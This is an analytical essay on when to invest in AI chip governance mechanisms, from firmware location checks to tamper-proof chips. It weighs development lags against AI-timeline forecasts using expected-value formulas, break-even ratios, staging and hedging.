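To compare *v* across periods, they considered three scenarios, in which AI companies fully automate AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. For each scenario, each of them guessed the chance of clearing four hurdles to a near-best future, assuming no takeover and that the earlier hurdles had been cleared. One hurdle is avoiding extreme concentration of power, in which fewer than 20 people control almost all the world's resources. Clearing the last hurdle requires that people don't fix their values too soon and that groups make the trades that would satisfy them all.

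| Chance of | Taylor: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes, such as war | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Giving power to people with good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Avoiding failures of reflection or bargaining | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
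| Value of the future, as published | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

The value is the product of the four chances. Taylor's is 29% higher for 2035 than for 2027, and MacAskill's is 54% higher. Lowering the risk of takeover by one percentage point in 2035 would therefore do as much good as lowering it by about 1.3 points (Taylor) or 1.5 points (MacAskill) in 2027. This comparison leaves out how likely each date is.

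The 2045 values are lower mainly because China is more likely to lead. Taylor guesses that the chance of China gaining a decisive advantage over everyone else is 10%, 30% and 50% for the three dates, and both of them think such a lead would often end with a few people holding nearly all the power. Taylor's four guesses for 2045 multiply to about 0.157, not the published 0.14. With that correction, her value for 2035 is about 75% higher than her value for 2045, rather than 93% higher, and 2035 still has the highest value.

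Neither Taylor nor MacAskill places much confidence in the numbers. Taylor describes most of hers as illegible guesses, and MacAskill is particularly unsure about the last hurdle. Most of the difference between 2027 and 2035 comes from the two hurdles about values and reflection, which are probably the hardest to estimate. Their absolute estimates also differ by a factor of about three to five, though only the ratios between dates matter here. Before the exercise, they expected the future to be better on longer timelines. Afterwards, they thought that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have put 2027 first. They consider the numbers less important than the principle that *v* belongs in the calculation.

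Forethought's advice therefore depends on the kind of work. For preventing takeover, Taylor and MacAskill think effort does most good if AI arrives two to ten years after January 2026. They advise experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once to aim at the near end of that range, because these people can probably reduce risk enough in early worlds to outweigh the lower value of the future in those worlds. They advise funders to aim closer to 2035. If AI arrives soon, there will be too few skilled people to spend tens of billions of dollars on, and too little time to train more. If it arrives later, organisations will have time to grow, and there might be a long period in which funders could hire roughly human-level AI systems to do safety work. For trajectory impact, they tentatively recommend aiming at around 2045, because more worlds avoid takeover and the gains in *v*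 then count for more.

Chip governance could contribute to both kinds of impact. A limit on training runs might prevent a takeover, and a treaty that both sides can verify might prevent a war or stop one country from gaining a decisive lead. On Taylor and MacAskill's reasoning, the treaty should keep more of its value in late worlds than the limit. A licensing system that let one government decide who can use AI could reduce *v*, so trajectory impact could be negative.

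### Levin's weights

Delaney thinks the arguments for short timelines are somewhat stronger and suggests that people focus on about the 30th percentile of their own forecast. That percentile falls around early 2029 in Greenblatt's forecast and around the start of 2033 in Ord's. Two people following the same advice could therefore reach different conclusions about a new chip design. Delaney calls the rule very simplistic. He says that in theory people should weigh their impact across every possible date, and that people with different jobs should specialise in different timelines even if they agree about the probabilities.

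Levin's method in *Timelines to what?* comes closer to that ideal. He starts with the decision-importance distribution that Greenblatt endorsed and multiplies each period's share by a leverage weight. The weight is 3 for work that helps in worlds before 2029, 1 for 2029 to 2036, and 1/3 after that. The products add up to 103.3 instead of 100, so he divides each one by that total.

| | Before 2029 | 2029–2032 | 2033–2036 | 2037 or later | Total |
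|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision importance | 15 | 25 | 20 | 40 | 100 |
| Leverage weight | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | |
| Product | 45 | 25 | 20 | 13.3 | 103.3 |
| Adjusted share | 44% | 24% | 19% | 13% | 100% |

He calls the result the DIAL (decision importance, adjusted for leverage) distribution. The adjustment cuts the share from 2033 onwards from 60% to 32%, and the share from 2037 onwards from 40% to 13%.

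The weights have a weak basis. Levin took them from a 2024 internal survey at Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker that publishes his blog, by crudely adapting the median answers to a slightly different question. He says they are quite possibly totally wrong, but finds the arguments for more extreme weights about as good as those for milder ones. It's also unclear whether respondents were thinking about the value of the future. If they considered only how much they could reduce risk, Taylor and MacAskill's estimates would lower the early weight, relative to 2035, from 3 to about 2.

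Some conclusions hold even if the weights are far off. With the unadjusted shares, Levin's master's degree is worth taking because it loses the 15 points before 2029 and gains 18 (40% of the 45 points for 2029 to 2036, after which he assumes it has no effect). It stops being worth taking once the early weight exceeds 1.2, so Levin's weight of 3 could be halved and the degree would still not be worth taking.

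The conclusion about a tamper-proof chip, which might be ready around 2037, depends much more on the late weight than on the early weight. If the late weight rises from a third to 1 and the early weight stays at 3, the share from 2037 onwards rises from Levin's 13% to 31%. If instead the early weight falls to 1 and the late weight stays at a third, the share rises only to 18%.

### Whether the weights fit chip hardware

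These weights describe general safety effort, and chip hardware differs from it, so its weights could be higher or lower. The early weight of 3 applies to work that can pay off before 2029. A new chip design started in 2027 can't, so the weight doesn't apply to the chip itself. But because early work gets more weight, the engineers and funders might do more good on something faster, such as firmware or inspections. How much this matters depends on how easily they could switch. A policy researcher probably could, but an expert in tamper-resistant enclosures might have little to offer an AI company's safety team.

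The late weight of a third partly reflects an expectation that many other people will join in over time. That is reasonable for research that newcomers can pick up quickly, but less so for hardware. FlexHEG had no active projects in early 2026, and a large programme that began in 2033 would still have to wait for chips to be designed and for data centres to replace their stock. Late funding can't make up for those years, which is a reason to give early hardware work a weight of more than a third in worlds where arrival comes after 2036.

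The difficulty of prediction is a reason to give less weight to work aimed at late arrival. Levin notes that a degree stays useful in many futures, whereas researchers preparing for late arrival have to guess what AI development will look like by then. Designers of a chip mechanism have to guess what future chips will look like, who will make them and what rules governments will want. FlexHEG's updatable rules help only with the last of these. The growth of China's chip industry could also leave cooperating governments with less control over the supply by the time a secure design is ready. A survey about general safety work can't show whether these problems outweigh the advantage of starting early.

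## Combining the parts into an expected value

The lag, the forecasts, the politics and the leverage all fit into one sum. For each future period, multiply how much the period counts by the chance that the mechanism is in place and by how much good it would then do. Add up the periods, then subtract the cost and the expected harm:

*V* = Σ (*w*<sub>t</sub> × *R*<sub>t</sub> × *E*<sub>t</sub>) − *C* − *H*.

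- *w*<sub>t</sub> is the weight of period *t*. It is a share, so it has no unit, and the weights add up to 1. It can be the probability that transformative AI arrives in that period or the period's decision importance, with or without an adjustment for leverage.
- *R*<sub>t</sub> is readiness, a probability from 0 to 1, averaged over the period. A chip that became widespread only in late 2032 would add little to readiness for 2029–2032, because it was missing for most of those years.
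- *E*<sub>t</sub> is the effect if ready, meaning how much good the mechanism would do in that period. Its unit is arbitrary but has to be the same throughout. In the example below, one unit is the good that the weaker of two designs would do.
- *C* and *H* are the cost and the expected harm, in the same unit as *E*.

Forethought similarly separates the probability of each timeline scenario from the expected impact of a strategy within it, and points out that a large difference in probability can outweigh a difference in leverage.

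Readiness can be partial. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that hardware governance can work without universal coverage if it covers the new computing power entering the market, because the uncovered share then shrinks. On that view, *R* could be the chance that a rule exists multiplied by the average share of computing power it covers. If every new chip complied from January 2033 and total computing power doubled every year, the average share over 2033–2036 would be about 66%. This method works for rules whose effect depends on the share covered, but not for a cap on dangerous training runs.

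### Two designs over four periods

The example compares a slow, strong design, such as a tamper-proof chip, with a fast, weak one, such as location and licence checks in firmware. The readiness figures are assumptions chosen to roughly fit the published lags. The weights are the decision-importance split that Greenblatt endorsed and Levin's version of it, adjusted for leverage.

| | Before 2029 | 2029–2032 | 2033–2036 | 2037 or later | Total |
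|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readiness, slow design (assumed) | 5% | 35% | 75% | 90% | |
| Readiness, fast design (assumed) | 50% | 80% | 90% | 90% | |
| **Decision importance** | 15% | 25% | 20% | 40% | 100% |
| Weight × readiness, slow | 0.0075 | 0.0875 | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| Weight × readiness, fast | 0.075 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.82 |
| **Adjusted for leverage** | 44% | 24% | 19% | 13% | 100% |
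| Weight × readiness, slow | 0.022 | 0.084 | 0.1425 | 0.117 | 0.37 |
| Weight × readiness, fast | 0.22 | 0.192 | 0.171 | 0.117 | 0.70 |

A total of 0.61 means that, on average, 61% of the importance falls at times when the slow design is in place. For the fast design, the figure is 82%. If each design's effect is the same in every period, the slow one has to be 0.815 ÷ 0.605, or about 1.35 times, as effective to match the fast one. With the leverage adjustment, it has to be about 1.9 times as effective.

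The fast design is ten times as likely to be ready before 2029, 2.3 times as likely in 2029–2032, 1.2 times as likely in 2033–2036, and no more likely after that. The break-even ratio is a weighted average of these four numbers, so it rises when the earlier periods get more weight.

With the leverage adjustment, a larger share of each design's value also comes by 2036. Between the first weights and the second, the share that comes after 2036 falls from about 60% to about 32% for the slow design and from 44% to 17% for the fast one. The slow design's value under the first weights therefore depends heavily on the 2040s, and on a chip designed around 2030 still being useful then.

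The same readiness figures give break-even ratios for other forecasts. The second column below multiplies each forecast by Levin's leverage weights of 3, 1, 1 and 1/3.

| Source of the weights | Break-even ratio | With leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Ord, transformative AI | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| Greenblatt, decision importance | 1.35 | 1.9 |
| Kokotajlo, early 2026, top-expert-level AI | 1.7 | 2.7 |

Ord and Kokotajlo disagree a lot about dates, but moving from Ord's forecast to Kokotajlo's raises the ratio only from 1.2 to 1.7. Applying the leverage weights to Ord's forecast has the same effect. Kokotajlo has since moved his dates earlier, which would raise the ratio in his row further.

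### Which input matters most

The next table changes one input at a time and shows how much more effective the slow design would then have to be.

| Change | Decision importance | Adjusted for leverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.35 | 1.92 |
| Slow design arrives four years earlier | 1.04 | 1.13 |
| Fast design's readiness before 2029 is 25%, not 50% | 1.29 | 1.61 |
| Slow design's first two readiness figures are 0% and 16% | 1.48 | 2.35 |
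| Weight after 2036 is halved | 1.49 | 2.09 |
| Both designs lose a quarter of their effect in 2033–2036 and half after that | 1.52 | 2.21 |
| Slow design arrives four years later | 2.13 | 3.98 |
| Slow design is half as likely to be ready in every period | 2.69 | 3.83 |

The 0% and 16% figures are probably more realistic than the original 5% and 35%. They are based on work starting in 2027 and every date in Petrie and Aarne's range of 3.7 to 7.9 years being equally likely. The example is therefore somewhat generous to the slow design, at least if it needs a new chip.

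The mechanisms could plausibly also lose effect over time. Ansari estimates that chip manufacturing will stay concentrated enough to impose them until about 2032 in a pessimistic case and 2036 in an optimistic one. He expects new factories and training spread across many sites to erode control. Under the first weights, most of the slow design's value comes after 2036.

Of the inputs in the table, the slow design's lag and chance of adoption matter most. The published lags for a new chip span a range of about eight years, so a four-year slip is quite possible. The fast design's early readiness matters least under the first weights, and the weight after 2036 matters least under the second.

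The effect if ready matters more than any of these because its plausible range is much wider. A location check might catch a smuggler shipping servers from Malaysia to China nearly as often as a tamper-proof chip would. The ratio of the chip's effect to the check's might then be 1.1, and the slow, tamper-proof design would lose under every set of weights above. Between two hostile governments, a check that the owner can rewrite might have a tenth of the effect of a tamper-proof one. The ratio would then be 10, and the slow design would win under every set of weights. For many uses, the use therefore determines which design is better, whatever the timelines.

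Ansari gives some support for this. He rates 20 mechanisms on a three-point scale for how well they fit four uses. The records that cloud companies already keep are a strong fit for domestic regulation but of limited use for a multilateral treaty. FlexHEG is a strong fit for the treaty, but he has reservations about it for domestic use. The ratings only rank the mechanisms, so they can't show whether one is 1.5 or 15 times as effective as another.

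The effect may also depend on a threshold. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a simple game-theoretic model in which a treaty is stable under three conditions. Each side must catch cheating quickly enough to keep the cheater's chance of winning the race at 75% or less, see at least a 10% chance of catastrophe without coordination, and consider winning no more than about 1.5 times as good as keeping the balance of power. A rough calculation gives nearly the same limits. If losing is worth nothing and keeping the agreement is worth 1, cheating is worth 0.75 × 0.9 × 1.5, or about 1.01. A government that put the chance of catastrophe at 20% would keep the agreement even if a cheater had an 83% chance of winning.

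On this model, a mechanism that detects cheating slightly too slowly might do almost nothing for the treaty, while a slightly faster one could sustain it. Doubling a mechanism's technical quality might therefore far more than double its effect, or leave it unchanged.

Sealed retrofits plus inspections are a middle option. Ansari argues that governance hardware should be tamper-evident, as in nuclear inspections. If he is right, this option would achieve much of what a tamper-proof chip could, and sooner. If the retrofit's readiness is 15%, 60%, 85% and 90%, its totals are 0.70 under the first weights and 0.49 under the second. The retrofit would need to be about 1.2 or 1.4 times as effective as firmware to be worth as much, and the tamper-proof chip would need to be about 1.2 or 1.3 times as effective as the retrofit. Under a treaty that allows inspections, I would expect the retrofit to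 meet its threshold, but the tamper-proof chip might not. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* acknowledges that simpler methods could make FlexHEG unnecessary if the main states trusted one another enough.

### Subtracting cost and harm

Petrie and Aarne's estimate of $10–100 million covers building a working FlexHEG. Every chip that carries the mechanism would then also cost more to make or run slightly slower. If the world spent an illustrative $300 billion a year on AI chips, a 1% increase would add $3 billion a year, thirty times the top of the development estimate. A philanthropic funder might reasonably count only the development money, but a government deciding whether to require the mechanism has to count both. Ansari does not estimate the costs of chip area, electricity and manufacturing, and how much passing all of a chip's data through a second processor would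 slow it down is still an open engineering question.

Most of the potential harm, such as a government abusing a licensing system, happens only if the mechanism is in place. That part of *H* is better subtracted from the effect in each period, before multiplying by readiness. The harm from driving buyers towards rival suppliers can begin as soon as governments announce a rule, so it belongs outside the sum.

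Accounting for harm can change which design ranks higher. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the slow design does 2 units of good and 0.6 units of harm, because it can switch chips off, while the fast one does 1 unit of good and 0.2 of harm. The slow design's net effect is then 1.4 against 0.8, or 1.75 times as much. It wins under the first weights, where the break-even ratio is 1.35, but loses under the second, where it is 1.9. Without the harm, the ratio would be 2 and the slow design would win under both. A FlexHEG that only verified claims and enforced nothing would probably do less harm, since it would give states no new coercive power, according to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*. It would also do less good against a government that had decided to leave an agreement.

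### Three errors

People can easily count policy tractability twice. Delaney lists both political tractability and work that must be done in sequence among the reasons to focus on longer timelines. For a chip mechanism, both also determine readiness. Suppose someone includes in *R* a 60% chance that a finished mechanism is adopted before 2029. If they also cut the early leverage weight by 40% because governments are slow, the early period counts for 36% of its full value instead of 60%. Someone who expects friendlier governments in the 2030s can make the same mistake in the other direction by raising both the late readiness and the late weight.

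One way to avoid this is to ask whether a factor would affect an unrelated AI safety project just as much. A factor that would, such as the number of other people working on the problem, belongs in leverage, while governments' willingness to require something in chips belongs in readiness. The word "tractability" makes the two harder to separate. On Multiplier, Levin uses it mainly to mean that people can aim their work better when they already know which companies and leaders matter, which has little to do with whether Congress will pass a chip bill. He adapted his leverage weights from answers to a slightly different survey question, so it's unclear how much policy tractability they already include.

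A second mistake is to treat the lag and the arrival date as independent. The formula uses the chance that a mechanism is ready in a period *given that* the important events happen then, which may differ from its unconditional chance. In an invented example, AI is equally likely to arrive in 2031 or 2037, and the mechanism is equally likely to be ready in 2030 or 2035. If the dates are independent, the mechanism has a 75% chance of being ready in time, since it is late only if it comes in 2035 and AI arrives in 2031. If early AI always goes with an early mechanism, the chance is 100%, and if early AI always goes with a late mechanism, it is 50%. Someone who assumes independence could therefore be right about both sets of dates and still be wrong by 25 percentage points in either direction.

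Short timelines could help or hinder chip governance. Forecasting AI Futures suggests that they could force governments to rush, make people worry about AI sooner, and provide AI that speeds up the engineering. They could also bring international tension and large-scale disasters that block the work. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes how they might help. After a serious incident, governments would extend security systems that some data centres already have. They would then use AI to write the software that checks claims about what chips computed, and devote at least as much computing power to other AIs that look for flaws in it.

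AI that writes software would help most with firmware and the rule-checking part of a FlexHEG, and much less with shortening a factory's production cycle or replacing the chips in a data centre. Early arrival probably also comes with rapid growth in chip production, which would spread a new mechanism faster once it shipped but leave more old chips without it. On balance, early arrival probably shortens the lag for firmware but could easily lengthen it for a tamper-proof chip.

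The third error is to assume that a mechanism has no value if it comes after AI arrives. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* argues that verification would probably become increasingly important in a world transformed by AI, even if the technology missed the first acute problems. The size of the error depends on how much value a late mechanism keeps. With Kokotajlo's early 2026 forecast as the weights, the slow design's total is 0.45 and the fast one's is 0.75. If we guess that a mechanism finished after arrival keeps half its value, and that each design has a 90% chance of eventually being ready, the totals rise to about 0.68 and 0.83, and the break-even ratio falls from 1.7 to 1.2.

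Half may be too generous, given the disruption Ord expects after transformative AI, but even a quarter would bring the ratio down to 1.4. The correction helps late designs most, and people with short timelines have the most reason to make it, because they put the most weight on AI arriving before a slow mechanism is ready. Anyone who uses the decision-importance weights should leave out the correction, since those weights already include decisions people make after AI arrives.

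### What the sum cannot show

The totals measure the value of having a mechanism, which can differ greatly from the value of working on it. To estimate the value of their work, a funder would replace *R* with the amount by which that work raises readiness. Nvidia already offers location checks, and members of Congress want a law on them, so these checks would probably spread without extra help. FlexHEG had no active projects in early 2026. For illustration, suppose that extra work raises the fast design's readiness by 10 points before 2029, by 5 points in 2029–2032, and not at all later, and raises the slow design's readiness by 5, 25, 35 and 20 points across the four periods. The gain is then 0.03 for the fast design and 0.22 for the slow one under the first weights, or 0.06 and 0.17 after adjusting for leverage. Even if the two designs were equally effective, work on the slow one would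 achieve eight times as much under the first weights and three times as much under the second.

This reverses the earlier ranking without changing any forecast of when AI will arrive. The reversal depends on the least certain numbers, since nobody can observe how ready a mechanism would have been without a particular grant. The slow design would also cost much more, so a funder would have to compare gains per dollar.

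Totals from different sets of weights are also not comparable. Levin rescaled his weights to add up to 100%, which removes any information about how much an hour of work achieves overall, so the fall from 0.61 to 0.37 doesn't mean that leverage makes the slow design 40% less valuable. Designs can only be compared under the same weights, and that comparison can't show whether either design is a better use of money than alignment research or lobbying. That would require estimating the effect of those alternatives in the same unit.

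Some benefits don't depend on coverage. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* points out that two governments could use a small batch of prototype chips they both trusted to run a joint, verifiable evaluation of a model, years before the mechanism reached most data centres. Better chip security would also help companies protect their models from theft. To include these benefits, the formula needs a separate readiness and effect for each, because a single readiness figure would be too low for the prototypes and too high for the treaty.

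## Starting now, waiting and hedging

Deciding whether a mechanism is worth having and deciding when to start work on it require separate calculations. Someone who was sure that AI would transform the world in 2060 should want tamper-proof chips by then, but could begin work on them in 2040 and lose nothing.

### What a later start loses

Suppose a mechanism has a lag of *L* years, and that AI arrives *T* years from now. If work starts today, the mechanism is in time when *T* is greater than *L*. If work starts *d* years from now, it is in time only when *T* is greater than *L* + *d*. The gain from starting today is the difference between the two chances:

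P(*T* > *L*) − P(*T* > *L* + *d*) = P(*L* < *T* ≤ *L* + *d*).

An early start therefore matters only if AI arrives between the two completion dates. If AI arrives sooner, both starts are too late, and if it arrives later, both are in time. The probability that AI arrives after *L* + *d* is a reason to build the mechanism eventually, but not to start early.

The next table compares starting in January 2027 with starting in January 2031. A firmware mechanism with a two-year lag would be ready in January 2029 or January 2033, and a new chip design with a six-year lag would be ready in January 2033 or January 2037.

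| Weights | Lag | In time if started in 2027 | In time if started in 2031 | Gain from starting now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's early 2026 forecast | 2 years | 72% | 37% | 35 points |
| Kokotajlo's early 2026 forecast | 6 years | 37% | 24% | 13 points |
| Greenblatt's decision importance | 2 years | 85% | 60% | 25 points |
| Greenblatt's decision importance | 6 years | 60% | 40% | 20 points |

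The two sets of weights measure different things. On Kokotajlo's forecast, the 35 points mean a 35% chance that firmware would be ready in time if work starts now but not if it starts four years later. The weights that Greenblatt endorsed in *Timelines to what?* cover the importance of decisions, not the arrival of AI, so the 25 points mean that after a four-year delay, the mechanism would be missing for decisions that carry a quarter of the total importance. The table therefore doesn't show that Greenblatt sees less reason to hurry than Kokotajlo. Greenblatt's forecast for the automation of AI research gives about 20 to 40 points for the same four years.

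Speeding up the firmware is worth more than speeding up the chip under both sets of weights, but the margins are very different. Kokotajlo's forecast peaks early and has a thin tail, so little of its probability falls between 2033 and 2037. Greenblatt's weights are much flatter.

Shorter timelines don't always make a mechanism more urgent. If someone puts 80% of their probability before 2029, hurrying firmware with a two-year lag can raise its chance of being ready in time by at most 20 percentage points, because it would be late in the other 80% of cases anyway. Hurrying helps most when a person's probability is concentrated just after the earliest date the mechanism could be ready.

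Waiting can also look wiser in hindsight than it was. On Kokotajlo's forecast, a chip design started in January 2027 has a 37% chance of being in time. Waiting until January 2031 to start lowers that to 24%, because there is about an even chance that AI arrives first. If AI hasn't arrived by then, though, the later design has nearly a 50% chance of being in time, and a funder who waited might conclude that the project had become a better bet.

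The rule assumes that a mechanism started later would be as effective once finished. It could be more effective, because engineers would know more about the chips it has to fit and the rules it has to enforce. On either set of weights, the chip design started in 2031 would have to be at least 1.5 times as effective as the one started in 2027 to make up for the lost time. It could also be less effective, because a delay lets more ungoverned chips accumulate and gives rival suppliers time to grow. If the later design were 30% less effective, starting now would gain a further 7 points on Kokotajlo's forecast (30% of 24) and 12 on Greenblatt's weights (30% of 40). Some of the probability beyond *L* + *d* would then be a reason to start now.

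### Work for early arrival now, work for late arrival later

A popular argument is that people should do the work aimed at early AI arrival now, because there will be no other chance to do it, and leave the work aimed at late arrival until later. If AI comes soon, the work aimed at late arrival was never needed, and if it comes late, there will still be time to do it.

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, gave this argument a formal version while at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He assumed that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, the chance of solving it rises with the logarithm of the resources spent on it. An extra unit of work is then worth less when the total will be larger. The value of work aimed at soon-arriving AI, relative to work aimed at later AI, is

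(*p*<sub>S</sub> / *p*<sub>L</sub>) × (*n*<sub>S</sub> / *n*<sub>L</sub>) × (*r*<sub>L</sub> / *r*<sub>S</sub>),

where *p* is the probability of each case, *n* is how relevant today's work would be to it, and *r* is the total resources it will ever receive. The median guesses of a few of his colleagues were 0.22, 1.5 and 10. They thought late arrival much more likely, but the product is 3.3, so work aimed at soon-arriving AI came out about three times as valuable. Most of the advantage comes from the 10, the guess that the problem would receive ten times as much work if AI came later.

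For a new chip design, that factor is misleading, because spending more later can't make up for the years that design and replacement take. Forethought makes a similar point about strategy in general: some work that is valuable on long timelines can't be put off without a loss. The argument for waiting also groups all late arrival dates together. Many people would consider 2035 late for AI to arrive, but a six-year project started in 2031 wouldn't finish until 2037.

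Cotton-Barratt counted AI as soon if it arrived within 20 years, which in 2015 meant by 2035. By his definition, firmware, retrofits and most new chip designs all count as work aimed at soon-arriving AI, so his result doesn't support doing the firmware now and leaving the chips until later. In a second model, where work done today attracts more work in future, work aimed at later AI came out about one and a half times as valuable as work aimed at soon-arriving AI. He thought the truth probably lay between the two models. A working prototype that persuades a government to fund a larger programme would fit the second model.

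The argument for waiting is much stronger when money can speed up the work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a mechanism needs 24 person-years of engineering, which a team can divide up, and then four years of production and replacement that nobody can shorten. Six engineers starting in January 2027 would have the mechanism in place by January 2035. Twenty-four engineers starting in January 2030 would finish by the same date with the same number of person-years. A funder who could hire the larger team could therefore wait three years and lose nothing, but no team could make up for a wait of more than four years. In practice a funder has less time to wait, because engineers get in each other's way.

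The software that checks a chip's records against the rules probably has a lot of this slack. AI systems are also making software easier to write, so a team that waits a year might get the same code with much less work. Collecting data on how often AI chips need repair has very little slack, because it requires watching a data centre for a while. Negotiation between governments probably has very little slack too.

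Partly finished work may have some value even if AI arrives first. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, a forum post about alignment research, argues that early AI researchers could take up unfinished lines of work, and would do so better with more human progress to guide them. One commenter agreed that some head start is better than none, but guessed that short timelines still cut the value of long-term research by about a factor of ten, because people could spend the same hours on work with an immediate use. For chip governance, a tested specification or a record of enclosures that failed would be useful to an AI engineer, who would still have to wait for manufacturing.

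Economists have studied a similar choice for firms. The standard advice is to wait when the payoff is uncertain, since the firm can learn more before committing its money. Majd and Pindyck (1987), in *Time to Build, Option Value, and Investment Decisions*, found that when a project is built in stages and its final value is moderately uncertain, a firm that invests whenever expected benefits exceed costs could invest far too much. Long building times can weaken or reverse the advice to wait. Maoz (2008), in *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship*, found that uncertainty discourages investment when the building lag is short, but moderate uncertainty encourages it when the lag is long enough. If the lag is long, a firm that waits for good news will have nothing to sell when the news comes. *Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice* adds that uncertainty can lead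 a firm to invest slightly earlier but build a smaller plant.

Starting early on a small scale also makes sense for slow chip mechanisms. But the economic models support this only loosely, because they describe firms facing uncertain profits, whereas a chip governance programme faces an uncertain deadline.

### Building in stages

Hedging means spending some money on plans that would help if the main plan is mistimed. For chip governance, a natural hedge is to build mechanisms in stages. Forecasting AI Futures suggests starting with software and firmware updates, moving to tamper-evident hardware with occasional inspections, and finishing with tamper-proof chips. Governments would cover the major data centres before the rest of the economy.

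Ansari recommends a similar combination for measuring how much a chip computes. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for its operations, memory accesses and traffic with other chips. Regulators could use them fairly soon where cloud companies cooperate. But engineers built the counters for debugging, and anyone who controls the firmware can access them, so Ansari rates this approach the weakest against a hostile owner. He would use a second processor in a sealed enclosure for international verification.

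Staging is a good hedge only if each stage is useful even when the next one never comes. Firmware alone would hinder smugglers, although IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* points out that there are many cheap ways to tamper with checks that aren't secured in the hardware. Sealed retrofits could support a treaty that allows inspections. Inspections need no new technology, but they are labour-intensive and can't be continuous, so a seal that shows what happened between visits makes each visit more useful.

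Suppose firmware is in place from January 2029 and does 1 unit of good, sealed retrofits replace it in January 2033 and do 3 units, and tamper-proof chips replace those in January 2037 and do 4 units. These effects are invented to show how the stages add up.

| What gets built | Greenblatt's decision importance | Kokotajlo's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware only | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Firmware, then retrofits | 2.05 | 1.46 |
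| All three stages | 2.45 | 1.70 |
| Tamper-proof chips only | 1.60 | 0.96 |

The full programme does better than tamper-proof chips alone because it does some good from 2029 and doesn't depend on the hardest step. If there were only a 50% chance that anyone could make tamper-proof chips work, the value of pursuing them alone would halve from 1.60 to 0.80 on Greenblatt's weights, while the value of the full programme would fall only from 2.45 to 2.25.

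The last stage adds only 0.40 under Greenblatt's weights and 0.24 under Kokotajlo's, though it is probably the most expensive. These figures depend on a guess that retrofits do three quarters as much good as tamper-proof chips. If two governments won't allow inspections, the last stage might provide nearly all the value, so whether to pay for it depends more on the politics a funder expects than on the funder's timelines.

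### What to pay for first

Early money does the most good when it buys information or keeps several later designs possible. Ord's 2014 essay on the timing of labour, published by the Global Priorities Project, advised against early specialist research, except for work that shows which parts of a problem deserve attention.

Adversarial testing fits this exception well. O'Gara and colleagues list robust protection against well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, as an open problem, and a funder can pay people to attack existing seals and enclosures long before anyone settles on a final design. The case for a tamper-proof chip becomes weaker if they can't break a sealed retrofit without leaving traces, but nobody should base a treaty on the retrofit if they break it easily. Intel's SGX, a secure region in ordinary processors, shows why testing should come before deployment. Ansari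 lists a series of attacks that made it hard to keep secure in practice.

Some of the most useful tests are cheap because they need no new hardware. Software can already recognise AI training from a cluster's power use and network traffic, and Ansari cites 95% accuracy across ten types of model. Nobody has systematically tested how well the software does when the owner disguises the training. He also found no published study of how often power monitoring alone would mistake other computing for AI training.

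Prototypes can show things that analysis can't, such as how much a chip slows down when all its data passes through a second processor. They also make promises to legislators more credible. Some early systems cost little. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers for checking chip locations would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, which a funder could justify under almost any view of AI timelines.

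Standards are also cheap, and committees usually take a long time to agree on them. A standard could specify how a chip proves its identity, what tests a seal must pass, and how much space a server should leave for a security module. Different companies could then compete to supply the module, and operators could replace a weak one without replacing the server.

Other spending would be mostly lost if AI came early. An enclosure engineered for one future server's production line is useless if the server never ships. The same goes for factory tooling, money spent replacing working chips, and a permanent body to manage the signing keys of a system that doesn't exist yet. The people such a project trains could probably move to protecting AI models from theft, so part of their wages would not be wasted.

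A funder can reduce the loss by paying in stages, and this causes no delay if the testing had to come first anyway. The top of Petrie and Aarne's range for a working FlexHEG is $100 million. Suppose the funder spends $10 million on prototypes and testing in 2027 and 2028, then commits the other $90 million in January 2029 if AI hasn't arrived and the tests went well. On Kokotajlo's forecast, there is a 72% chance that AI hasn't arrived by then. If the tests have a 50% chance of success, an invented figure, the chance of paying the $90 million is 36% and the expected cost is about $42 million. Waiting until 2029 to start would also save the $10 million if AI arrived first, but it would delay the mechanism by two years.

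### What hedging costs

Hedging takes money from work that could help sooner. If the chance of success rises with the logarithm of spending, as Cotton-Barratt assumes, an extra dollar on a scenario with probability *p* that already receives *x* dollars is worth an amount proportional to *p*/*x*. The best split makes this value equal across scenarios, so spending on each should be proportional to its probability.

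Kokotajlo's forecast gives AI a 35% chance of arriving in 2029–2032, when only firmware could be ready, and a 37% chance of arriving later, when a new chip could be ready too. The rule would therefore split a chip governance budget almost evenly between firmware and a new chip, which is a lot of hedging for someone with fairly short timelines. This somewhat overstates the case for hedging, because the rule treats the two scenarios as separate even though firmware would help in both.

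The rule also applies to everyone's spending combined. If chipmakers are already paying for location checks, a philanthropist who wants the right overall split should put more than half of their money into slower mechanisms. The rule doesn't work for small sums, because funding a tenth of an enclosure project doesn't produce a tenth of the benefit. A funder with $1 million should probably choose one test or prototype and leave the rest of the portfolio to others.

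The skilled labor this work uses may matter more than the money. Forethought expects skilled people to be scarcer than funding if AI arrives soon. Spending on enclosures might therefore displace little urgent work, but a hardware security engineer who spends 2027 on a chip for 2037 isn't protecting today's models from theft. Lobbying has a similar limit, because a legislator who agrees to one chip bill may have little patience for another.

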